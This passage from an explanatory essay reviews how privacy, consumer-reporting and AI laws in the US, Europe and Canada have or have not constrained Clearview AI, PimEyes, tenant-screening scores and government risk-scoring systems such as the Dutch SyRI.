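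They objected that victims would make more money the more Clearview expanded "the invasion of privacy that the case was brought to stop". The objection has force, because a class member hoping for a large payment would want police to run more searches. But the class might otherwise have received nothing. If it had won at trial and bankrupted Clearview, its members would have had to share any remaining assets with the company's other creditors, and somebody might have bought the gallery.

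The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026, for a different reason. Everyone who had agreed to the deal on behalf of the class lived in one of the four favoured states. The people who would get only one share had no representative with a separate lawyer, so the court couldn't tell whether ten to one was fair. Hamilton wrote that Illinois residents probably had the strongest claims, and that equal shares would have been unfair to them.

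The judges found that the lack of an injunction was not an inherent flaw. Only the Illinois subclass had claims under BIPA, so that law could not support a nationwide order, and the ACLU settlement already provided much of what an injunction might have added. The nationwide class relied on unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should give up money it has unfairly gained at someone else's expense. Courts usually remedy unjust enrichment with money, and the rules vary by state. The judges also noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated.

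The case went back to the trial court, where the parties can negotiate again. Clearview's lawyer said the company had been setting aside part of its revenue since the 2025 approval. Six years after the first lawsuits, Clearview has lost its private customers because of BIPA, but the people in its gallery have not yet received any compensation.

### Is a face search free speech?

Clearview's most ambitious defence is that the First Amendment protects what it does. If courts accepted this defence, no consent law could stop an American company from computing face templates from public photographs.

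Clearview's argument that its work is protected speech has not succeeded so far. In August 2021, the judge in the ACLU case refused to dismiss the lawsuit on free speech grounds. In California, activists sued Clearview for invading their privacy, and the company asked the courts to dismiss the claims, citing a state law against lawsuits meant to silence people. An appeals court refused, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court*. The activists seemed to accept that sending search results to the police could be a form of speech, but they objected to Clearview's earlier collection and analysis of their faces for profit.

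The court pointed out that Clearview sells its results in confidence and forbids customers from publishing them or using them in court, so it is hard to see them as contributing to public debate. But the court decided only that the case could continue, not that Clearview had broken the law.

A reporter covered by BIPA would need consent to make a template of someone's face, but could still collect and publish photographs, names and court files without it. This partly answers the worry that privacy laws would stop journalists from compiling public records. The consent requirement would still hinder an investigation that depended on identifying a stranger, such as an unnamed man at a riot.

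### Unpaid fines in Europe

The GDPR treats a face template used for identification as sensitive data, so a company normally needs explicit consent to process it. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* reports that regulators in five countries found Clearview's practices unlawful after campaigners complained in 2021. The Dutch regulator reached the same conclusion in 2024.

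| Regulator | Decision | Penalty | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Nothing by April 2025 |
| Britain | 2022 | £7,552,800 | Nothing; appeal pending |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Nothing by September 2024 |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for not complying | Nothing by September 2024 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for not complying | No payment reported |
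| Austria | 2023 | Order to erase one person's data | No fine |

The EU fines alone total €95.7 million, excluding the extra Dutch penalty. According to an investigation by the Greek news organisation Solomon (2025), Clearview had paid none of its European fines by April 2025 and had apparently not deleted Europeans' data.

In France, a larger penalty made little difference. The regulator gave Clearview two months to comply and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports that the company sent no proof of compliance, so the regulator added €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at that rate. In TechCrunch's *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again for failing to comply*, a spokesperson said the company hadn't paid any of it.

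Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and isn't subject to the GDPR, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). This is a weak legal defence, because the GDPR can apply to companies without an office in Europe, but Clearview's absence makes fines hard to collect. Regulators have no European bank account to seize, and American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. Three years after fining Clearview, the Italian regulator was still asking the FTC for help even to notify the company formally, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

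The Dutch regulator has also looked for people other than Clearview it can act against. It warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview would be illegal, and said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors personally. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* notes that Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal. Losing that right means little to a company that intends to stay out of the Netherlands.

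Fines on Clearview's customers have been easier to enforce. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. It also told the police to train their staff and to make sure, as far as possible, that Clearview erased the pictures officers had uploaded.

The unpaid fines may still have some effect. CPO Magazine argues that they warn off similar companies and make it harder for Clearview to set up in the EU. This is plausible, because authorities could seize anything Clearview owned there. But the company doesn't need European customers to collect European faces, and an American officer can still search for someone whose only photographs are on a French website.

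### What counts as monitoring?

Britain is the only place in Europe where Clearview has contested its fine. The dispute is about whether British law applies to the company. UK data protection law, copied from the GDPR, covers a foreign company if its data processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview says it matches faces and doesn't monitor anybody.

The First-tier Tribunal, which heard the case first, decided in 2023 that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb. By this test, smoking, playing a sport or holding a placard is behaviour, but a name or hair colour is not. Police who look through Clearview's results learn how a person behaves, so the tribunal concluded that Clearview's customers were monitoring people and that its work was related to that monitoring. Clearview still won, because the tribunal thought the law did not cover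 services for foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that outcome on 6 October 2025. It held that the exception covers activities over which EU countries have kept control, and that a private company doesn't qualify just because its customers are foreign police. It also read "monitoring" behaviour more broadly than the first tribunal did, to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that somebody might later use to profile a person, even if no human is watching.

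The broad reading fits face search engines, because most people in a gallery will never be searched for. If only active watching counted, a company could copy billions of faces without monitoring anyone, and the law would apply only once a customer took an interest in a particular person. But the broad reading could also cover many foreign companies that index the web, including ordinary search engines, and British regulators couldn't realistically supervise them all.

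Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work is related to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments takes it outside the law. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case to support the regulator, argues that Clearview must lose if it monitors people itself.

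No judgment had been reported by early December. Even if the regulator wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. The regulator would then have to collect the money from a company with no British office.

The enforcement notice that came with the fine could matter more than the fine itself, since Clearview has said that having to delete data could end its business. The notice would also be hard to carry out, because Clearview's gallery doesn't record where people live. Only about one image in fifty has location data, so the company would need another way to work out which faces belong to British residents.

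British police stopped using Clearview more than two years before the regulator fined the company. UK organisations ran 721 searches on a trial basis between June 2019 and March 2020. The trial ended two months after *The New York Times* revealed what the company was doing, so publicity is a likelier explanation than the fine.

### The criminal complaint and the AI Act

Because fines had not stopped Clearview, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in October 2025. The GDPR lets EU countries add their own criminal penalties, and Austria punishes some deliberate misuse of personal data with up to a year in prison. Prosecutors can also pursue individuals and ask other EU countries for help. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, pointed out that European authorities run cross-border criminal procedures even for stolen bicycles.

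A successful criminal case in Austria would make it risky for Clearview's executives to travel to Europe, which an unpaid corporate fine does not. But prosecutors would first have to take up the complaint, and there has been no report that they have. They would also need to prove intent. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a possible precedent for companies outside the EU.

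The EU has also banned the way face search engines build their galleries. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. "Untargeted" means collecting whatever faces the software finds, rather than looking for a particular person. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines have applied since August 2025, but several countries missed the deadline for naming an authority to impose them.

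No regulator is publicly known to have fined anyone under this ban. The ban is clearer than the GDPR because a company can't argue that it had a legitimate reason for scraping. But it may not reach as far outside the EU. The Act mainly covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose results people use there. Clearview could argue that a search by a sheriff in Florida meets none of these conditions, even if it returns a picture of someone in Vienna. The GDPR covers the monitoring of people in Europe wherever the customer is, so it remains the better legal basis against Clearview. The ban would be easier to apply to an engine that sells searches to Europeans.

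### Canada

Clearview had customers in Canada, including the national police, so Canadian regulators could take business away from it. The privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec investigated the company together, and it left the Canadian market before they finished. They concluded that it had broken federal and provincial law. In 2021 the three provinces ordered it to stop offering its service there, stop collecting images of residents' faces without consent and delete the ones it had.

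Clearview's withdrawal counts as a success for Canadian law, although the publicity of 2020 probably contributed. The company has challenged the orders and has not announced that it deleted anything. In British Columbia it argued that a provincial law could not bind a company with no business in the province, but the province's Court of Appeal rejected this in February 2026. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that, according to the court, Clearview's argument would make any company that gathers personal information from the internet "immune from domestic privacy laws". The lower court had found that collecting the faces of people in British Columbia was itself a real and substantial connection to the province.

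In Alberta, Clearview argued that it didn't need consent to collect pictures from social media because they were publicly available. In 2025 Justice Colin Feasby ruled against the company, though he agreed with part of its constitutional argument and found that Alberta's exception for public information was too narrow. The commissioner had acted against Clearview but not against others who collect public material online, and Feasby took this as a sign that some of this collecting is harmless. But he accepted that the province had a substantial interest in keeping people's pictures out of a face recognition database, because people don't expect their posts to end up there.

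The Alberta ruling comes closest to applying Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Although an ordinary search engine and a face search engine may copy the same photograph, the judge treated them differently because of what people expected to happen to the photograph.

Courts in British Columbia and Britain have ruled that local privacy law can apply to a company with no office there. These rulings make it easier for regulators to issue orders, but neither gives them a way to check what is on Clearview's servers. Australia's regulator had the same problem. It ordered Clearview to delete Australians' faces in 2021, and in 2024 announced that it would take no further action, without saying that the company had complied.

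### PimEyes

PimEyes sells face searches to the general public in Europe and the United States, so it breaks more of these rules, as written, than Clearview does. No regulator is publicly known to have made it pay a fine, delete its gallery or leave a market.

The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes in December 2022. By then the company had moved its registration from Poland, where the GDPR would have been easy to enforce, to the Seychelles and then to Belize. Its owner also lived outside the EU. A regulator or a private claimant would first have to find out which company to pursue and where it kept its money.

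PimEyes blocked searches for children's faces after years of press coverage about how people could misuse the service, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. The ACLU injunction binds only Clearview, so the letting agent in the invented flat viewing couldn't search Clearview's gallery but could still pay for a PimEyes subscription.

In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article about Clearview and PimEyes, Vlačihová calls the Clearview case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says it is not going well. Enforcing the GDPR against PimEyes may be harder, because Clearview at least has a known address in New York, as well as investors and government contracts to protect.

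### Why some limits worked

The amount of money at stake doesn't explain the difference between Illinois and Europe. European regulators fined Clearview about €96 million, nearly twice the estimated value of the class settlement, but apparently collected nothing. In Illinois, the ACLU got a nationwide injunction without asking for damages.

A court's power to punish a company for disobeying mattered more. Clearview is an American company with American customers, so an Illinois judge can hold it in contempt, and other states' courts will generally enforce the judgment. Hamilton notes that Clearview extended its opt-out beyond Illinois, or stopped doing business in some states, when new biometric privacy laws required it. Facebook and Google had even more to lose, because they could not realistically abandon their users in Illinois and Texas.

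Letting individuals sue also made a difference, mainly by bringing cases sooner. The first BIPA suits against Clearview came within weeks of the *New York Times* article in January 2020, while France did not fine the company until October 2022. Private lawyers had a reason to act quickly, since they could earn a share of the damages. But they also had an interest in reaching a deal that paid, and in the class action they pursued one that every original class representative had refused.

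Large damages work best against a company that can afford them. Facebook could pay $650 million and delete its face templates without giving up its main business. Clearview had little money, and its gallery of faces was its business. A full award would probably have bankrupted it, and a smaller one gave the class a share in its growth. For a small company like this, an injunction limiting its customers or its gallery is likely to change more than a claim for money.

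Europeans might have more success suing Clearview for damages than their regulators have had fining it. The GDPR lets people claim compensation, and many US states will enforce a foreign court's award of damages even though they won't enforce a foreign fine. A New York judge would still ask whether the European court had jurisdiction over Clearview, and the company would argue that it didn't. Nobody has tried this against Clearview on a large scale.

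Almost all of these successes limited private use. The injunction left Clearview free to sell to ICE and, outside Illinois, to police departments. None of the laws described here would have prevented the search that put Angela Lipps in jail. BIPA has kept landlords and stalkers out of the largest gallery, though they can still use PimEyes. It has done very little to limit police use outside Illinois, and the ban on sales to Illinois police ends in 2027.

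## Have laws on scores and decisions worked?

Laws on scores and decisions apply to the link, score and act steps, whether or not the process began with a photograph. They could help the woman at the flat viewing even if the face search was legal. Their record of changing conduct is mixed. American screening companies have paid penalties and changed their procedures, and a Dutch court stopped a government risk-scoring system. The EU's ban on social scoring has not led to any announced enforcement.

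### When is a score a consumer report?

The main American law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers much more than credit. Its definition of a consumer report, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; rules of construction*, includes any communication by a consumer reporting agency about someone's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living". The communication qualifies if anyone uses it, or the agency expects it to be used, to help decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, including a tenancy. It can be a score or a list of records. A vendor that sold the score of 41 to letting agents for screening applicants would have to obey the Act.

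The agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". It must show people their files on request, name its sources, and investigate disputes, normally within 30 days. It generally can't report arrests or lawsuits more than seven years old, but it can report convictions of any age. This rule probably explains why CrimSAFE's time limit was much shorter for charges than for convictions.

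These duties work best for people who know that someone is checking them. An agency may sell a report only for a permitted purpose, which for a landlord usually means a transaction that the consumer started. Someone who has only come to look at a flat may not have started one, so selling the report on the woman at the door might have been illegal. The letting agent would also have had to tell her that a report had counted against her. But he said only that the flat was taken, so she had no reason to suspect that he owed her a notice. Even if he had sent one, another tenant could have moved in before the vendor finished investigating the eviction suit.

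### What did the penalties change?

In 2023, TransUnion agreed to a $15 million settlement, of which the FTC said $11 million would go to consumers. The company also had to keep sealed and unresolved eviction cases out of its reports, tell people where its records came from, and publish a sample refusal letter that prompts landlords to share the report. It had already stopped listing the same eviction case more than once in April 2021, but only after it learned of the FTC's investigation. The required changes probably mattered more than the payment, which was about a day and a half of TransUnion's 2023 revenue.

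In July 2026 another screening company, RentGrow, agreed to pay $2.25 million over similar allegations. According to the FTC, RentGrow sometimes listed the same case several times, even though its supplier had sent accurate information. The FTC said RentGrow also matched court records to some applicants using old addresses and middle names from a LexisNexis database, but didn't name that database when people asked for its sources. An applicant could see someone else's eviction in their report without being able to find the wrong address that had linked it to them.

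RentGrow also dismissed some disputes as "invalid" and did nothing further. In other cases it corrected the report and told the applicant that it had informed the property manager, but it had told the manager that nothing had changed. GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations* says a federal court has entered the order, which prohibits these practices.

RentGrow, like TransUnion, allegedly did nothing about its duplicate listings until the FTC began investigating. This suggests that companies meet the duty of accuracy mainly when they expect someone to check. The case doesn't prove that RentGrow ignored a competitor's punishment, because some of the listings may date from before the TransUnion settlement.

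Individuals can sue too, but proving that a company broke the law is not always enough. In the case Sergio Ramirez brought over a false terrorist alert, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that 1,853 people could claim damages because TransUnion had sent their alerts to businesses. Another 6,332 people had the same kind of alert in their files but could not claim damages, because TransUnion had not sent theirs to anyone. Under BIPA, by contrast, people in a face gallery can sue in Illinois courts without showing that anyone searched for them.

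### Sellers who disclaim regulated uses

A company can avoid the Act by selling the same information for other purposes. In 2014 Lindsey Kidd was the leading candidate for a job with Georgia's public health department. The department looked her up on CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters records service, which wrongly listed a theft conviction. The department rejected her, and she could not get the mistake corrected in time.

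Kidd sued Thomson Reuters and lost. The Second Circuit held in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp* (2019) that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to supply consumer reports. Thomson Reuters sold CLEAR for purposes such as fraud prevention and police work. It vetted subscribers, made them promise not to use the service for hiring or credit, and asked them to confirm an approved purpose before each search for an individual. The department had broken its promise, but that didn't change what Thomson Reuters intended.

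The company did enforce its controls in some cases. It received reports that 46 of the 144 million CLEAR searches between 2012 and 2016 were for a forbidden purpose, and it closed the accounts behind ten of them. But a candidate who never hears about a search can't report it, so the true number of forbidden searches could be much higher.

A disclaimer doesn't protect a company that advertises the uses it disclaims. In 2014 the people-search site Instant Checkmate paid a penalty after inviting landlords to "check out tenants before they rent". The FTC said this advertising made it a consumer reporting agency. The penalty evidently wasn't enough, because in 2023 the company and its sister site TruthFinder agreed to pay $5.8 million over new allegations. The FTC warned that any company marketing its reports for screening tenants or employees must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That September,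 Subscription Insider found a disclaimer in tiny print at the bottom of Instant Checkmate's home page, and visitors could search the site without agreeing to anything.

The gap is large, since nearly all of California's registered brokers say the Act does not cover them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed closing it in December 2024. Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026) explain in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* that whether the Act covered a report would have depended partly on how the buyer used it, whatever the seller intended. The proposal would also have treated any data on someone's income tier as a consumer report, so it would probably have covered the broker's guess at the woman's income. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

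Sellers can reasonably object that they can't control every customer, but the person with the false record couldn't have prevented the misuse either, and under the intent test she bears the harm.

A landlord who has an AI agent search the web may never buy a report, which raises the question of whether the Act covers the agent's supplier. In 2024 the CFPB advised that a company could be a consumer reporting agency if it supplied software that assembles or evaluates information about workers. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, along with almost all its other guidance on the Act.

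The courts may now settle part of the question. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software rates candidates from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They argue that these scores and the dossiers behind them are consumer reports that Eightfold never disclosed. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the software also labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. By April the case had moved to a federal court in California. Employers buy these scores specifically for hiring, so it is harder for Eightfold than for Thomson Reuters to claim that it intended another use.

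### Who enforces the Act in 2026?

The CFPB has largely stopped its enforcement work. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had begun one new case since adopting its new priorities, whereas it used to begin between 8 and 56 a year. These figures cover all its work, including mortgages and student loans. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counted six credit reporting matters that the bureau dismissed in 2025. The bureau says the changes reduce the burden of regulation and respect the limits of its legal powers.

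The CFPB has also considered supervising fewer companies. Under one option, only credit-reporting companies with at least $41 million in annual revenue would qualify for supervision, up from $7 million. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Rolling Back Auto Loan, Credit Reporting Supervision* reports an estimate that at least six of the about 250 companies in the market would still qualify.

The FTC still brings cases, such as the one against RentGrow, but private lawyers bring far more. In *FCRA Liability Reform* (2026), CDIA, the trade association for credit-reporting companies, counts 8,369 lawsuits under the Act in 2025, 37.4% more than the year before. That is about 700 a month, and *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (Anthony and DiPasquale, 2026) reports 894 in May 2026, so private suits have continued at a high rate while the bureau has withdrawn.

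CDIA cites the increase in lawsuits as a reason to limit liability. It argues that the risk of unlimited class action damages makes insurance hard to get and pushes small companies to sell themselves to larger ones. The number of lawsuits can't show whether companies have become less accurate or lawyers have become more active. But because the CFPB is doing so little, a cap on damages would weaken the enforcement that remains.

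### State laws in force

Texas has banned social scoring since January 2026, but only by government bodies. Much of the ban's wording comes from the EU's. A Texas city could not use AI to copy Rongcheng's scheme, but landlords could still buy scores. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban.

Since July 2025, Minnesota has given people rights when a private company profiles them for a significant decision, such as one about housing. They can question the result, learn the reason for it and ask what they could have done to get a different one. Like most state privacy laws, the law exempts data regulated by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. A tenant may therefore have to rely on the federal Act for an ordinary screening report and on state law for a score from a seller the Act doesn't cover.

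Other states have focused on hiring. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell people when they use it for employment decisions. California's rules on automated hiring have applied since October 2025, and Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* notes that they may treat the software vendor as the employer's agent. That would make it harder for a vendor to argue, as SafeRent did about landlords, that only its customer makes the decisions.

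These laws are too new to show much effect, but New York City's experience is discouraging. The city has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

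The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (October 2025) argues that the federal Act generally overrides state rules on credit reports. Judges don't have to accept this reading, but companies can cite it when states try to regulate what goes into a report.

### Who makes an automated decision under EU law?

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

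The SCHUFA case tested whether companies could avoid this rule by having one calculate the score and another make the decision. A bank refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which declined to reveal how it weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. But the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, so the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company.

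In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. American vendors have had more success arguing that the customer makes the decision. Mary Louis's SafeRent score would probably meet the European test easily, since Metropolitan refused to override it and nobody at the company had any discretion to do so.

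The test is harder to apply when a lender considers several factors. After the ruling, SCHUFA said most of its customers did not base their decisions mainly on its scores, but an applicant can't check how a bank made its decision. A lender could also have an employee approve whatever the software recommends, although regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025 concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know which of their data the company had used and how. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the details to a court or regulator, which decides how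 much the customer may see.

A useful explanation for the woman at the flat viewing would be that an eviction suit lowered her score by 35 points and that she would have scored 76 without it. She could then reply that the suit involved someone else. An explanation that only listed "court records" among the inputs would not reveal the mistake.

Some practices have changed. SCHUFA used to keep records of completed personal insolvencies for three years. In March 2023, after an adviser to the court concluded in related cases that this was unlawful, SCHUFA cut the period to six months, which it said would help about 250,000 people. It later announced a simpler score based on 12 published criteria. The rulings probably encouraged this, though SCHUFA had also faced years of public criticism. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining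 automated credit card refusals. These examples all come from Germany and involve people who had applied for something or had a credit file they knew about.

### What the EU's social scoring ban covers

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans social scoring only if somebody sells or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead to worse treatment that either occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

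The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. It doesn't have to be the only reason for the treatment, and one organisation can produce it for another to use. The ban covers companies as well as governments. The Future of Privacy Forum lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, most of which concern public bodies:

- a tax authority that picks people for inspection using their social habits or internet connections
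- a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or from social media
- a job centre that scores unemployed people on their health or marital status
- an insurer that uses unrelated bank data to refuse life insurance or charge more for it.

Like ordinary credit scoring, fraud checks based on relevant transactions and car insurance priced on driving data fall outside the ban, as long as the consequences are proportionate. Passengers' ratings of a driver also fall outside it, unless an AI system combines them with other data in a way that meets the ban's conditions. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

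### Three cases

No court has applied the ban to anything like the systems in the table, so the results are predictions. Each case assumes that the operator is in the EU.

| Condition | City point system | Landlord's score from social media | Shop watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluates or classifies people | Doubtful if it only adds points | Yes, if a model rates the posts | Doubtful: staff choose who is listed |
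| Uses behaviour or traits over time | Yes | Yes, if the posts span months or years | Yes for repeat offenders |
| Unrelated or disproportionate treatment | Yes | Probably | Not usually |
| Likely result | Banned only if it uses AI | Probably banned | Probably allowed |

A European city that copied Meritown's point system in a spreadsheet might escape the AI Act's ban, even though the system has almost everything the ban is aimed at, including penalties in one part of life for behaviour in another. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Meritown's score is a simple sum. The city would still have to comply with the GDPR and human rights law. The ban would apply much more clearly if the city used a model to judge residents' behaviour from their posts.

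A landlord who scores applicants on years of social media posts uses information from friendships, hobbies and politics to decide about housing. The landlord could argue that some posts are relevant, such as one about wrecking a previous flat, but a post about a rent protest has much less to do with whether someone pays the rent. EU consumer credit rules forbid lenders from taking data from social networks, but they don't cover landlords.

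The condition about time may leave another gap. A landlord who used software to infer conscientiousness from one doorbell photograph could call this a one-off assessment, which the Commission generally treats as outside the ban. That would be odd, because a score from one photograph rests on weaker evidence than a score from years of posts.

A shop that bars a repeat thief is responding to behaviour in the same setting, and its face recognition software only finds people staff have already listed. Treating the person as a thief in every nearby shop because of £10 worth of toilet roll would be harder to justify. Madison Square Garden's list of lawyers looks more like social scoring, because the venue used it to keep people out of concerts over their employers' lawsuits. But people made that list too, so the ban on social scoring might not apply, however unfair the treatment was. The GDPR's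 rules on face templates would be a more promising basis for a complaint.

### No announced enforcement

By mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, no authority had announced any action under the social scoring ban. The ban may have discouraged companies from launching some products, but this would be hard to detect. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that the European Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and prohibited practices. National authorities are still more likely than the Commission to act against a city or a landlord.

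Stricter duties for lawful but risky scoring were due to take effect on the same day. They cover AI used for purposes such as credit assessment and hiring, and include managing risks, checking data quality and arranging human oversight. The National Law Review reports that an amendment published on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, postponed them until 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

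The delay leaves the social scoring ban and GDPR rights in place, but for another 16 months, a company selling an AI credit score has no duty under the AI Act to test the quality of its data. An applicant with a bad score has to find any problem with the data afterwards. Even when the duties begin, they may not help many tenants, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not tenant screening by private landlords.

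### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

The clearest success against a scoring system came from human rights law. The Dutch government used SyRI ("system risk indication") in poorer neighbourhoods, linking government records to look for possible benefit, tax and employment fraud. The law behind it allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model then picked out people for officials to investigate. SyRI did the link and score steps without photographs.

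Campaign groups and two well-known writers sued the state. The government would not reveal the model or its risk indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It didn't automatically tell people that the system had processed their data or marked them as a risk.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But neither the court nor the people in the data could check whether the interference was justified or whether the model discriminated, because they did not know how the model worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

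The claimants did not need to show that SyRI had wrongly accused any particular person. That made their challenge much better suited to secret scoring than a law that depends on someone disputing a refusal. Suing the state also helped, because a Dutch court can bind the Dutch government, whereas European regulators have not managed to bind Clearview AI.

The ruling did not end risk scoring by Dutch authorities. The tax administration had its own blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the FSV, with records on more than 270,000 people. It switched the list off weeks after the SyRI judgment, following press reports. The data protection regulator later found that the FSV had no legal basis or properly defined purpose, and fined the tax administration €3.7 million.

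In 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had kept using an adapted form of SyRI's methods in some neighbourhoods after the ruling. Parliament has also passed a law, in force since 2025, that lets certain partnerships of public bodies, and in some cases banks, pool personal data to fight organised and financial crime. Opponents call it "Super SyRI". It gives the government a new legal basis for linking records on a large scale, though it isn't a direct replacement for SyRI because it was not designed to screen whole neighbourhoods for benefit fraud.
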